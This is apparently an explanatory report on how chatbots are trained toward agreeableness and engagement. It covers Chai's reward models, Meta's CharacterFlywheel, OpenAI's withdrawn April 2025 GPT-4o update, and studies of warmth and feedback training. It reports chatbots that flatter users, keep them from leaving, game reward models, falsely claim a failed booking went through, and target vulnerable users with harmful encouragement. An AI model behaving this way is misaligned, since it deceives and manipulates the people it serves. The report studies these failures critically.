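# Agreeable and persuasive chatbots: how they are designed and what this does to user engagement

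## What agreeable, persuasive and engaging mean for a chatbot

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Current chatbots run on large language models, which produce text by predicting what comes next. Some are general assistants, such as ChatGPT and Claude. Others are AI companions, such as Replika and Character.AI, which companies offer as a friend, partner or confidant. People use both kinds for companionship. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults, a third of whom had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, more often through a general assistant than through a companion app. The makers of both kinds decide how warmly the chatbot speaks and how readily it approves of what people tell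 it. Those choices may affect how long people stay, whether they come back and what they believe afterwards.

Suppose a user writes: "I can't stand my job, so I'm quitting on Friday to sell hand-painted phone cases. I've sold three so far, all to friends. What do you think?"

A candid and cold reply would be: "Three sales to friends do not show demand. At that rate the cases will not replace your salary." A candid and warm reply includes both facts: "It sounds as if this job has worn you out, and it takes nerve to sell something you painted yourself. Three sales to friends don't show demand yet, though, and at that rate the cases won't replace your salary." A sycophantic reply omits them: "Three sales already? People clearly want these. Quitting is exactly the bold move a founder makes." A reply meant to persuade the user not to quit yet might be: "Please don't hand in your notice on Friday.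 Work out how many cases a month would cover your rent, and try to sell that many while the salary still comes in. Will you give it three months?"

The message is invented, but people do ask chatbots such things. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that people sought personal guidance in about 6% of a large sample of conversations, and that 26% of these guidance conversations concerned work and careers. One of the company's examples of sycophancy is a model telling someone that quitting tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call". Anthropic's automatic grader, itself a Claude model, detected sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations.

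Agreeableness is a chatbot's overall tendency, across many replies, to be warm, accommodating and approving. An agreeable chatbot need not say anything false. The warm reply above, for example, makes the same two points as the cold one. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) defines warmth as the degree to which a model's output leads users to infer good intentions.

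Sycophancy is agreement, praise or validation that the facts or the merits of the case do not warrant. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test with three necessary conditions. The user gives a cue, such as a belief or a hope; the reply shifts towards it; and the shift makes the reply less grounded in evidence, less critical of premises or less likely to correct the user. The reply about founders meets all three, because it treats three purchases by friends as proof of a market. If the user had sold three hundred cases to strangers, similar enthusiasm might have been fair. A rater therefore needs to know the facts of the case and cannot identify sycophancy from tone. A cold reply can also be sycophantic, such as "Correct. Three sales confirm demand. Resign on Friday."

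A chatbot can be sycophantic without agreeing with the user. Cheng (2025) uses the term social sycophancy for replies that affirm the user's actions or self-image, and gives the example of someone who writes that they think they did something wrong. A model that answers "no, you did what was right for you" contradicts the person's stated belief but gives them the comfort they were hoping for. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) distinguishes adopting a user's position from overrating the position or its author. For example, a chatbot could tell our user not to quit and still overpraise the phone cases. The paper finds that most excessive praise goes to what the user has produced.

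Relationship-seeking is behaviour that invites a bond. None of the four replies does it, but any of them could end with: "I used to dread Mondays too. I'll be thinking of you on Friday, so come back and tell me how it went." That ending gives no opinion of the plan, but it includes a claim of lived experience, a simulated emotion and a sign of personal investment, all of which Kirk and colleagues count as relationship-seeking. OpenAI (2025) tries to set a limit on such behaviour in the Model Spec, its document on how its models should behave. The assistant may offer to talk to a user who feels lonely tonight, but it may not tell the user how special they are to it or say it wishes it could hold them.

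Persuasion is an attempt to change what someone believes, feels or does by communicating with them. Dale Carnegie's 1936 manual *How to Win Friends and Influence People* recommends being agreeable as a way to persuade people, but a chatbot can persuade without approving of anything, as it does in the plea for three months. That plea is also honest, since the user can check the sum about the rent. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) calls this rational persuasion, which succeeds only if the evidence holds up when the listener examines it.

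Manipulation influences people by bypassing or exploiting their judgement rather than informing it. For example, "After all your parents gave up for you, you'd throw this away?" uses guilt to push someone towards a sensible outcome. This definition doesn't fit every case. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) points out that charm and peer pressure can manipulate without obviously bypassing reason, while taking someone's word for something does bypass it and is usually harmless. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) locates manipulation partly in undisclosed aims, such as selling an upgrade or retaining the user, so the wording alone doesn't always show whether a message is manipulative. "Don't decide tonight, let's talk it through" is decent advice, but it can be manipulative if somebody chose that line because it lengthens sessions.

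OpenAI's rules include a case close to the one above. A user who is sick of their job demands a resignation letter for the next day. In the approved reply, the assistant reminds the user that they are saving for a home before drafting the letter. OpenAI describes the aim of such reminders as never to persuade, only to make sure that user and assistant understand each other. This claim is hard to sustain under the broad definition of persuasion, since the reminder might change what the user does. The rules do exclude pressing the concern after the user has understood it and decided.

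### How a chatbot gets its manner

The developer first pretrains a model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. The resulting model has no settled manner and can imitate a drill sergeant as readily as a nurse, but it learns which habits go together in human writing. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that warm wording and a reluctance to contradict people are two such habits.

The developer then fine-tunes the model on example replies that people or existing models have written to show the desired behaviour. Ibrahim and colleagues used this step to test their suspicion. They took real conversations, had the chatbot's replies rewritten in a warmer tone that was meant to leave the content unchanged, and trained five models on the result. On questions with checkable answers, the warm models' error rate rose by 7.43 percentage points on average, and by 11 points when the user had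 stated a wrong belief. Three models trained on cold rewrites of the same conversations did about as well as the originals, or better. Warmth and sycophancy are different, but training these models to be warmer also made them somewhat more sycophantic.

The next step is reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce replies that earn a high reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the company withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model too eager to please, describes how this works. The model writes replies to a prompt, each reply is scored using a set of reward signals, and training adjusts the model towards the higher-scoring ones. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. People cannot rate every reply, so developers often train a second model, the reward model, to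 score them.

The weight given to each signal can change which reply scores higher. Suppose there are only two signals, correctness and liking, and their weights sum to one. The warm, candid reply about the phone cases scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.5 for liking, while the sycophantic one scores 0.3 and 0.9. If liking has a weight of 0.2, the candid reply wins by 0.82 to 0.42. If the weight is 0.7, it loses by 0.62 to 0.72. The order flips at 0.6. These figures are invented and real systems are more complicated, but they show how a company can end up with a sycophantic chatbot without anyone having asked for one. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) treats this lack of intent as the main difference from human sycophancy, because a human flatterer wants something, whereas a chatbot's flattery results from what its makers optimised.

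The same training methods can also reduce sycophancy. Anthropic trained a model on scenarios based on the kinds of pushback that had made its earlier models give in, and the new model was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor when giving relationship advice. The company does not attribute the whole drop to the new training data, because other things also changed between the two models.

After training, the company that runs the chatbot can still change its manner with a system prompt, a set of instructions the model receives before the conversation. In the preprint of the warmth study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), the researchers instructed two of the original models to be warm. Errors also rose, but by a smaller amount and less consistently than after fine-tuning.

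The interface around the model includes voices, stored memories, notifications and buttons. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) reports that in August 2025 ChatGPT began showing pop-up suggestions to take a break during long sessions. A change like that can alter how long people stay without changing the model.

### What the engagement figures miss

Engagement is how much people use a product. The longest-used measure for social chatbots is the number of messages, or turns, per session. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (2018) uses it to measure the success of XiaoIce, a companion that Microsoft released in China in 2014, and treats a higher average as a sign of better engagement. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018) reports an average of 23 turns per session and a record session of 7,151 turns lasting more than 29 hours, and presents such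 figures to demonstrate XiaoIce's value in users' daily lives.

A turn count cannot support that conclusion. Someone may talk for 29 hours because they enjoy it, because they are distressed and have nobody else to talk to, or because the chatbot is slow to get to the point. In *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress* (2026), one participant complained that the exchange lasted "much longer than I cared for", while others wanted more questions. XiaoIce's designers acknowledge that adding practical skills often shortens sessions at first, because users get things done faster.

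Heavy chatbot use can look like success when it reflects need. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines logs from heavy users, some of whom had exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. This is a correlation, and people who already plan to chat for longer may be more likely to express romantic interest. Still, these conversations would count as successes if engagement were measured only by the number of messages.

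The average number of messages per session can rise even when an app is losing users. Suppose an app has 100 users who each hold one session a day. Half send 30 messages and half send 6, so the average is 18. If a change to the app then drives away the half who send 6, the average rises to 30.

Time spent has most of the same faults, and it also counts minutes when the window is open but the user is away. OpenAI says it cares less about time spent than about whether people did what they came to do, and that less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked. But it does track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly.

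Retention is the share of users who come back a given number of days after first use. Padding a conversation does little to raise it, so it measures lasting use better than conversation length does. But it doesn't show why users return, and it counts someone who solved their problem and left as a loss. People can also keep seeking an experience they enjoy less and less. Kirk and colleagues call this a gap between liking and wanting, and found signs of it within four weeks.

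Many experiments last a single session and cannot observe whether participants come back, so researchers ask them whether they would use the chatbot again. Participants make this prediction minutes after the conversation and lose nothing by saying yes. Even people's accounts of their current use can differ greatly from their chat records. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI. Only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51.0% used terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner" when asked to describe their chatbot in their own words. Of the 237 who shared their chats, 92.9% had at least one conversation that the researchers classed as companionship. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since one such conversation does not make companionship anyone's main reason, and people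 who share their chats may differ from those who don't. But if people describe their present habits this loosely, their predictions about next month deserve even less trust.

### Why companies count, and what to ask of each case

These figures matter because they are closely tied to revenue, and which figure matters most depends on how the company makes money. Subscriptions bring in money when users renew, so retention matters most. Under a flat fee, an extra hour of chat adds computing costs but no revenue. OpenAI itself says that people whom ChatGPT helps will want more from it and subscribe long term. With advertising, longer conversations are more valuable because they leave room for more advertisements. When users can buy extra features or something the chatbot recommends within the conversation, revenue depends on trust and on the timing of the offer.

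None of this requires a company to work against its users. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) does list engagement targets and commercial incentives among the possible causes of harm, but as hypotheses for others to test. The paper also distinguishes what a person wants now from what that person wants to want. For example, a smoker may want a cigarette but also want to quit, and a usage log would record only the smoking.

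When people say a chatbot is built to hook its users, it helps to check what its makers optimised it for. Company papers and training descriptions can show this, and the aim may be more ordinary than people suspect. Finding out whether people then used the chatbot more requires usage logs, covering weeks if the claim is about lasting use.

Whether agreeableness caused a change in users' behavior is the hardest question to settle. The usual tool is an A/B test, in which a company randomly gives users one of two versions of a product and compares what they do. Random assignment shows that the new version made the difference, but not which part of it did, and an update usually changes several things at once. Even researchers who tried to change only warmth found this difficult. The warm models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained also wrote shorter replies, averaging 734 characters against 877,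 so the team had to correct for length before it could attribute the errors to warmth.

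## Chai: a companion app trained to keep users talking

Chai Research runs Chai, an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. The company reports on its website that it has twelve engineers and a million daily users. It has been unusually open about what it trains its models to do. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) tried to build a chatbot that people would talk to for longer and come back to more often. They published their formulas, test results and the anonymised conversations they trained on.

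The chatbot was a version of GPT-J 6B, an open model from 2021 with six billion parameters. Chai fine-tuned it on novels and other literature because fine-tuning on ordinary dialogue had made it bland. The model is tiny by present standards and the results are dated, but few companies have described so plainly how they turned user behaviour into a training target.

### From conversations to labels

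Developers often train a reward model by paying people to compare replies. Irvine and colleagues thought this too slow and expensive, and they doubted that hired raters could easily judge how engaging a reply was. They looked instead at what users did. Their main measure was mean conversation length, or MCL, the average number of messages a user sends per session:

MCL = (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_M) / M

M is the number of sessions, n₁ is the number of user messages in the first session, and so on. Three sessions with 4, 10 and 16 user messages have an MCL of 10.

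MCL is measured over a set of sessions, but a reward model has to score single replies, so the team tried three ways of labelling each reply.

The continuation label counts a reply as engaging if the user sent at least K more messages after it. In a conversation of N turns, where a turn is one user message and the chatbot's answer, N − i user messages follow reply i. The reply gets a 1 if N − i is at least K, and a 0 otherwise. For a conversation of five turns, this gives:

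| Reply | User messages after it | Label if K = 1 | Label if K = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | engaging | engaging |
| 2 | 3 | engaging | engaging |
| 3 | 2 | engaging | engaging |
| 4 | 1 | engaging | not engaging |
| 5 | 0 | not engaging | not engaging |

The ranges in the paper's equation overlap, so one reply falls into both classes, but the definition in words is clear. K = 2 worked best in the company's tests, but the published text gives the size of the gain only as the placeholder "X%".

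The retry label is based on a button that lets Chai's users ask for a different reply. A reply gets a 0 if the user pressed the button and a 1 if not. The star label is based on ratings from one to four stars, which the app requests for about 5% of replies. A reply gets a 1 if it receives at least a chosen number of stars.

None of these labels requires a hired rater, so they are cheap and plentiful. In a blog post about the same work, Chai reports serving over 70 million replies a day. Users retried about 14 million of these (20%) but gave star ratings to only 700,000 (1%). About 6 million conversations ended each day, after roughly 11 replies each. Users also rewrote 3% of replies, which the company took as a sign of serious frustration.

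### How the app picks a reply

The reward model was a small version of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, with 124 million parameters. It reads the recent conversation and a possible next reply, and estimates the probability that this reply would get a 1:

R(reply) = P(label = 1, given the reply and the conversation so far)

Chai then used a method called best-of-N selection. The chatbot writes N different replies to the same message, the reward model scores each, and the app shows the user only the highest-scoring one. Chai normally used N = 4. This method selects among the chatbot's replies without changing the chatbot itself.

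Suppose a user writes that it is late and they have work in the morning. The chatbot drafts four replies. One wishes them a good night, one wishes them luck at work, one makes a joke, and one says they can't leave before hearing what was in the letter. The user will probably stop chatting after the good night, which the continuation label records as a failure, but may well ask about the letter, which it records as a success. After training on millions of such cases, the reward model could give the four drafts scores of 0.3, 0.35, 0.5 and 0.7 (invented numbers), and the app would show the one about the letter. The procedure doesn't take into account that the user wanted to sleep. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) tests farewell lines of this kind directly.

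With K = 1, the last reply in every conversation counts as a failure, whatever the reason the conversation ended. The user may have had to leave, or may have reached the free plan's limit of 70 messages a day. Such endings add noise, much of which averages out in a large dataset. But graceful goodbyes consistently come just before the end, so with more data the reward model learns to penalize them more reliably. The company's blog post describes the signal as whether the model sent a message that "resulted in the end of a conversation", which assumes that the reply was the cause.

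Irvine and colleagues did not analyse the content of the replies that Chai's system chose, so it is unknown whether the system learned to obstruct goodbyes. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* found that, in the logs it examined, conversations went on for longer after messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its abilities or claimed to be sentient. A reward model trained on such logs with a continuation label could learn to give those claims higher scores even if they did not cause the conversations to last longer, because a correlation is enough for it to do so.

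### Longer conversations and returning users

The company ran A/B tests on live users. It compared the plain chatbot with the same chatbot using a reward model to choose its replies, and measured mean conversation length (MCL) over the next twelve hours or more. If a reward model beat the previous best on MCL, the company ran a longer test, following groups of at least 10,000 new users for thirty days.

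Conversations became much longer. The team trained reward models on between 62,000 and 24 million labelled replies, and each tenfold increase in data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in MCL. With all 24 million replies the gain was about 50%, although about 14 points came from giving the reward model more of the conversation as input. Making the reward model ten times larger added only 5 points. Irvine and colleagues report a gain of "up to 70%" in their abstract, but the largest in their detailed results is 54%, which came from combining the reward model with a better underlying chatbot. The reward model alone produced a gain of at most 51%.

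Drafting sixteen replies instead of four lengthened conversations by a further 13.6%. But each draft takes computing time and users dislike waiting, so Chai stayed with four. When the team deliberately delayed replies by one second, MCL fell by 3%, and a two-second delay cut it by 6%.

All these averages leave out the longest conversations. On one day in October 2022, half of Chai's 531,044 conversations had ten messages or fewer, while 0.1% of them, or about 530, had more than 5,000. A few conversations that long can skew an average, so the team computed MCL only from conversations of up to 100 messages. This is a sensible statistical fix, but it means the company's main measure could not show what happened to its heaviest users. It also means that if a better reply stretches a conversation from 90 messages to 150, the conversation drops out of the average and MCL goes down.

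The most informative result comes from a thirty-day test of three reward models, which the team trained on the continuation label, the retry label, and a combined label that required both. The figures are changes relative to the same chatbot without a reward model:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
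| The user does not retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The combined label produced the paper's main result, a relative increase in retention of more than 30%. If 10% of users would otherwise still have been active on day 30 (an invented figure), the reward model would have raised that to about 13%. The advantage grew over the month, so it was probably more than a novelty effect.

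Conversations lengthened most when the model predicted whether the user would continue, but this label improved retention least. The retry label barely changed conversation length but had twice the effect on retention. The difference in retention between these two labels is larger than the stated margins of error, but the difference between the retry label and the combined label is not. Irvine and colleagues had assumed that people who find a chatbot captivating will both talk longer and come back more often. Their experiment suggests that these two behaviours are partly separate. Some replies may keep a user in the conversation without giving them much reason to return.

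This is also a problem for the way Chai screened its models. The company's blog post calls day-30 retention its "north star metric" and MCL a quicker approximation to it. But a reward model trained only on retries would have failed the MCL screen, and it got a thirty-day test only because the team ran one specially to compare the labels. Screening by conversation length can therefore discard models that users would have come back to.

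The star label lengthened conversations much less than the continuation label did. Reward models that predicted at least two or at least three stars raised MCL by about 9%, and one that predicted the full four stars had no clear effect. These results do not establish that approval matters little for engagement, because 84% of the ratings were already four stars, which left the reward model with few bad examples to learn from, and the team did not report retention for these versions.

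### Why this does not show that agreeableness works

Chai's A/B tests leave little doubt that choosing replies by predicted engagement made people use the app more, but they do not show which quality of those replies was responsible. The reward model may have given higher scores to warm and approving replies, or just as easily to replies that made sense, stayed in character or ended on a cliffhanger. Chai's users come for storytelling and role-play as well as company, and a threatening villain can be more engaging in a story than an agreeable friend.

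If agreeableness played a part, it most likely did so through the retry label, since people may well ask for another reply when a chatbot contradicts or refuses them. But they also ask for one when it repeats itself or forgets the plot. Irvine and colleagues neither rated the chosen and rejected drafts for agreeableness nor compared the reward model's scores for warm and cold versions of the same reply, so their study can't separate these reasons.

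Chai's next paper on the subject, *Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), points to the appeal of a changeable manner, which has little to do with being nice. The researchers combined three chatbots, two with 6 billion parameters and one with 13 billion, into a mixture they called Blended. At each turn the app picks one of the three at random to write the reply. Each chatbot sees the whole conversation, including what the others wrote, so the user experiences a single character whose manner varies somewhat.

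They measured engagement as the share of the original group of users who were active around a given time, and fitted a curve to its decline:

E(t) = α × t^γ

If t is measured in days, α is the share of users active on day 1, and γ, which is normally negative, sets how fast that share falls. For example, two hypothetical chatbots both start with 40% of their users active. The one with a γ of −0.5 still has 10% active on day 16, while the one with a γ of −0.4 has about 13%, almost a third more. The curve is useful because it separates a chatbot's initial appeal from its ability to keep users.

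Lu and colleagues compared a chatbot with a control by taking the ratio of their two curves. On a logarithmic scale this ratio is a straight line, whose intercept gives the difference at the start and whose slope gives the difference in decay. Blended had the highest starting engagement and the slowest decay in engagement of all the systems tested. On day 20 it was ahead of each of its three components and of GPT-3.5, a much larger OpenAI model that needed about twenty times as much computation per reply. Vicuna, one of the components, lost users more slowly than Blended, but it kept so few at the start that the researchers estimated it would need about a year to match Blended's retention.

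The ranking is more trustworthy than the numbers. Taken literally, the coefficients would put Blended's engagement on day 20 thousands of times above the control's, so the table presumably uses a scale that the paper does not explain. The group sizes are also unclear, since the text gives at least 10,000 users and a figure caption gives 5,000. The comparison with GPT-3.5 also involved more than model size, because Chai had fine-tuned the three small models on conversations and used its reward model to choose their replies. The paper describes no such preparation for GPT-3.5.

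Lu and colleagues credit the result to variety, because each model contributes different strengths and the conversation becomes less predictable. They did not test this explanation against others. Still, Blended did better than any of its component models, without anyone making those models more agreeable.

### What companies have published since

Chai's *Applied Research*, a page covering the company's work up to February 2025, still lists reward models and the rejection of low-scoring drafts among the company's standard techniques. It also links better AI to increases in "monetization and engagement". Other companion companies have published much less. In 2026, Meta's researchers, who had an obvious interest in the subject, described the methods behind Character.AI and Replika as still opaque.

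Meta has since published the fullest account of the practice. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people can create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was to improve engagement, which the paper splits into breadth and depth. Breadth is the average share of periods in a test week in which a user was active. Depth is the average amount of use among active users. Tracking both is useful because depth alone can rise when light users leave. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch in July 2024 improved on the version before. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. These tests lasted seven days, so they are weaker evidence of lasting use than Chai's thirty-day tests.

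Meta uses a version of Chai's continuation label with a time limit, predicting whether the user will reply within ten minutes. Its main reward comes from trained raters who compare pairs of replies for how engaging they are. Meta uses the predictions of user behaviour only as an extra score when it selects good replies to train the next version on. Nie and colleagues concluded that such predictions were unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning, because a model can raise the score without improving the conversation. Thumbs-up data was also flawed because users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when flattery is common.

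Version 12 of Chai's model beat the previous version in 70.7% of comparisons scored by the reward model, which was trained on user conversations. But when real users tried it, breadth was flat and depth fell by 2.9%. Version 12 had learned to get high scores from the reward model, partly by using a lot of emojis. Since then the team has treated a win rate above 65% as a warning sign.

Meta's account, unlike Chai's, also shows how the chatbot's tone changed as the company optimised for engagement. Between the first version and the fifteenth, the share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, and the share that an automatic judge classed as cooperative rose from under 60% to over 80%. Preachy replies became rarer. At least by these measures, the chatbot became more agreeable.

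It is harder to say that the agreeable tone brought people back, because the makers were also working to reduce lectures and needless refusals at the same time. Some habits also spread without being rewarded. In one experiment, the team hid all emojis from the reward model, but the chatbot's use of them still more than doubled during training because it was imitating earlier messages in the conversations. Nie and colleagues tested several other changes separately, but they report no such test for tone. Letting users ask for pictures raised breadth by 1.7%, a different training algorithm raised it by 1.5%, and training on fresher conversations raised depth by 10.6%.

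## OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had started to flatter people and agree with almost anything. The company published two explanations in the following week. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a later New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of them anonymous. OpenAI's account and the newspaper's match on most of the events but differ on how clearly staff foresaw the problem.

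### How the update reached users

OpenAI builds an update by testing many small changes to training separately and then combining them. According to OpenAI, the changes in this update concerned user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies.

Engineers made many candidate versions, narrowed them to a handful using intelligence and safety tests, and tried these on some users in an A/B test. The best performer was called HH inside the company. Four unnamed employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI wrote only that the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. It says its A/B tests measure usage patterns, among other things, but does not mention return visits in this case. The claim that HH brought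 people back therefore comes only from those employees, and nobody has published the size of the effect.

Staff also talk to each new model before release, in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". The company admits that some testers found HH's behaviour slightly off, but says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing and that some testers worried more about the change in tone and style. But a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the reporters that HH had felt off to the team because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion stayed outside the formal testing, but they leave different impressions of how much the decision-makers knew.

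OpenAI did not test for sycophancy before release, although its rival Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. Managers therefore had to weigh favorable user data against the unease of a few colleagues, and they chose to release the update. OpenAI has since called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Complaints started at once. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it had potential. OpenAI later described more serious faults, saying the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Fortune pointed out that the behaviour broke OpenAI's Model Spec, under which the assistant should help users rather than flatter them. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt as a stopgap, and on Monday it began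 restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about a day.

Oddly, HH won an A/B test but caused an outcry when it was released. The people who complained were OpenAI's most vocal users, not a random sample, so perhaps most users did like HH. Or perhaps a compliment that pleases people once annoys them by the twentieth time. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, supports the second reading, since it attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI withdrew HH too soon for anyone to find out which reading is right.

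The rollback did not remove the problem either. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG, which was itself one of the "last couple of" updates that chief executive Sam Altman had called too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company kept GG because an older version would have been worse at maths, science and coding. They also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalised and three died. These cases cannot establish that flattery caused the crises, and OpenAI says it is still unclear how large a part chatbots play in them.

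If GG was already sycophantic, the new thumbs signal cannot be the whole explanation. A Wall Street Journal article, reposted in Low (2025), *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, describes an older practice of training GPT-4o on what users liked. ChatGPT showed users two replies side by side, millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on which one they picked. Staff called the method "local user preference optimization", or LUPO, and some of them warned that relying on it too much could make the model unsafe.

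### Why users' ratings reward agreement

People often give a chatbot's reply a thumbs-up because it agrees with them. Suppose 100 people each tell a chatbot something they believe, and 80 of them are right. A candid chatbot agrees with those 80 and corrects the other 20, while an agreeable one agrees with all 100. If everyone the chatbot agrees with gives a thumbs-up, and half of those it corrects give a thumbs-up and the other half a thumbs-down, the candid chatbot gets 90 thumbs-up and the agreeable one gets 100. The agreeable chatbot scores higher only because it agrees with the 20 people who are wrong. These numbers are invented, but even a slight preference for agreement among real users is enough for a chatbot to learn it in training.

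Vanity is only part of the reason users rate bad replies highly. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that users rate a reply before they experience its consequences, and that they can't always see what the chatbot did. For example, someone who quits a job on a chatbot's bad advice may have rated that advice weeks before running out of money.

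Researchers knew about this problem well before April 2025, and one had described the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021. Perez and colleagues (2022) and Sharma and colleagues (2023), both cited by Williams and colleagues, showed that language models tend to confirm what users believe. They also found some evidence that training on human preferences contributes to this tendency, but it remained unclear how much came from that training and how much from the human writing that models learn from first. After the rollback, experts told Fortune (2025) that the problem affected the whole industry and that small fixes would probably not be enough.

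OpenAI's diagnosis was that the changes in HH, taken together, had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. As with the replies about the phone cases, the weights decide which reply wins. Say a candid reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on thumbs, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs carry a share *w* of the total weight, the combined scores are:

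candid = 0.8 × (1 − w) + 0.5 × w = 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering = 0.6 × (1 − w) + 0.9 × w = 0.6 + 0.3w

| Weight on thumbs | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 33.3% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The tipping point is one third. In general, it equals the candid reply's lead on the main reward divided by the sum of the two leads, here 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4). This helps explain OpenAI's statement that each change had looked beneficial by itself. Suppose thumbs have a weight of 25%, which is safe in the example. Suppose also that another change to training halves the candid reply's lead on the main reward, from 0.2 to 0.1. That change is safe by itself, because the candid reply still leads if thumbs have no weight. A team that tested the two changes separately would therefore approve both. But with both in place, the tipping point falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4),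 or 20%, and the flattering reply wins.

The real system used more signals than this, and OpenAI has not disclosed how it weighted them. The employees' account is more definite than the company's. They told the Times that staff had traced the problem to training that gave too much weight to exchanges users liked. OpenAI presented its explanation as an early assessment and said several changes may have contributed. It also saw cases where ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory increased it generally.

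### Training a chatbot on simulated thumbs

Williams and colleagues had tested this kind of training five months before HH. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that already had safety training, and used other language models to play its users and rate its replies. In each round, they trained the chatbot towards the highest-rated conversations and away from the lowest-rated ones, until the ratings stopped rising.

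In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave high ratings to encouragement. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging them. In another, users asked the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool always failed without their seeing it. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to ask whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. When users asked about politics, it learned to agree strongly even with extreme views.

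These results are less surprising than they sound, because the researchers had set up the users to reward bad replies. In a more revealing experiment, only 2% of the simulated therapy users were easily swayed, and the rest preferred sound advice. The chatbot learned to identify the vulnerable 2% from background information about each user, and it encouraged them to harm themselves or others while treating everyone else properly. It did this even when the background information did not describe the vulnerable users as gullible. A company that looked only at average results would therefore miss the harm.

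Existing tests for sycophancy and toxicity did little to reveal the harmful behaviour, because the trained models often scored about the same as before. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data improved the test scores but changed the harmful behaviour little, even when these examples made up three quarters of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from lying, but the chatbot then learned to talk people out of booking, which is harder to detect.

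No real people took part in the study, so it could not measure how many people reward bad replies or how strongly. The largest model tested had 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. But the study does show that training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can produce worse behavior than flattery.

### Training a chatbot to be warm

Sycophancy can also increase without any ratings. Ibrahim and colleagues at Oxford trained five models, including GPT-4o, to be warmer. They used only 3,667 rewritten replies and never asked users what they liked. The warm models made more mistakes than the originals.

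The models then answered questions from four sets, covering trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the set. Warmth training raised these error rates by an average of between 4.9 and 8.6 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, which are larger than any of these averages and presumably refer to particular models and conditions.

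The accuracy gap between the warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when users mentioned feeling sad and narrowed to about 5 when they expressed admiration for the chatbot. In the paper's example, a user says they feel down about everything and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one expresses sympathy and agrees that the Earth is flat. The loss of accuracy with sad users is a particular concern because they are presumably among the people most likely to look for a warm chatbot.

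The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, with one exception in the smallest model. They also refused harmful requests about as often. A company that ran only these tests would have had no reason to hold back a warm model.

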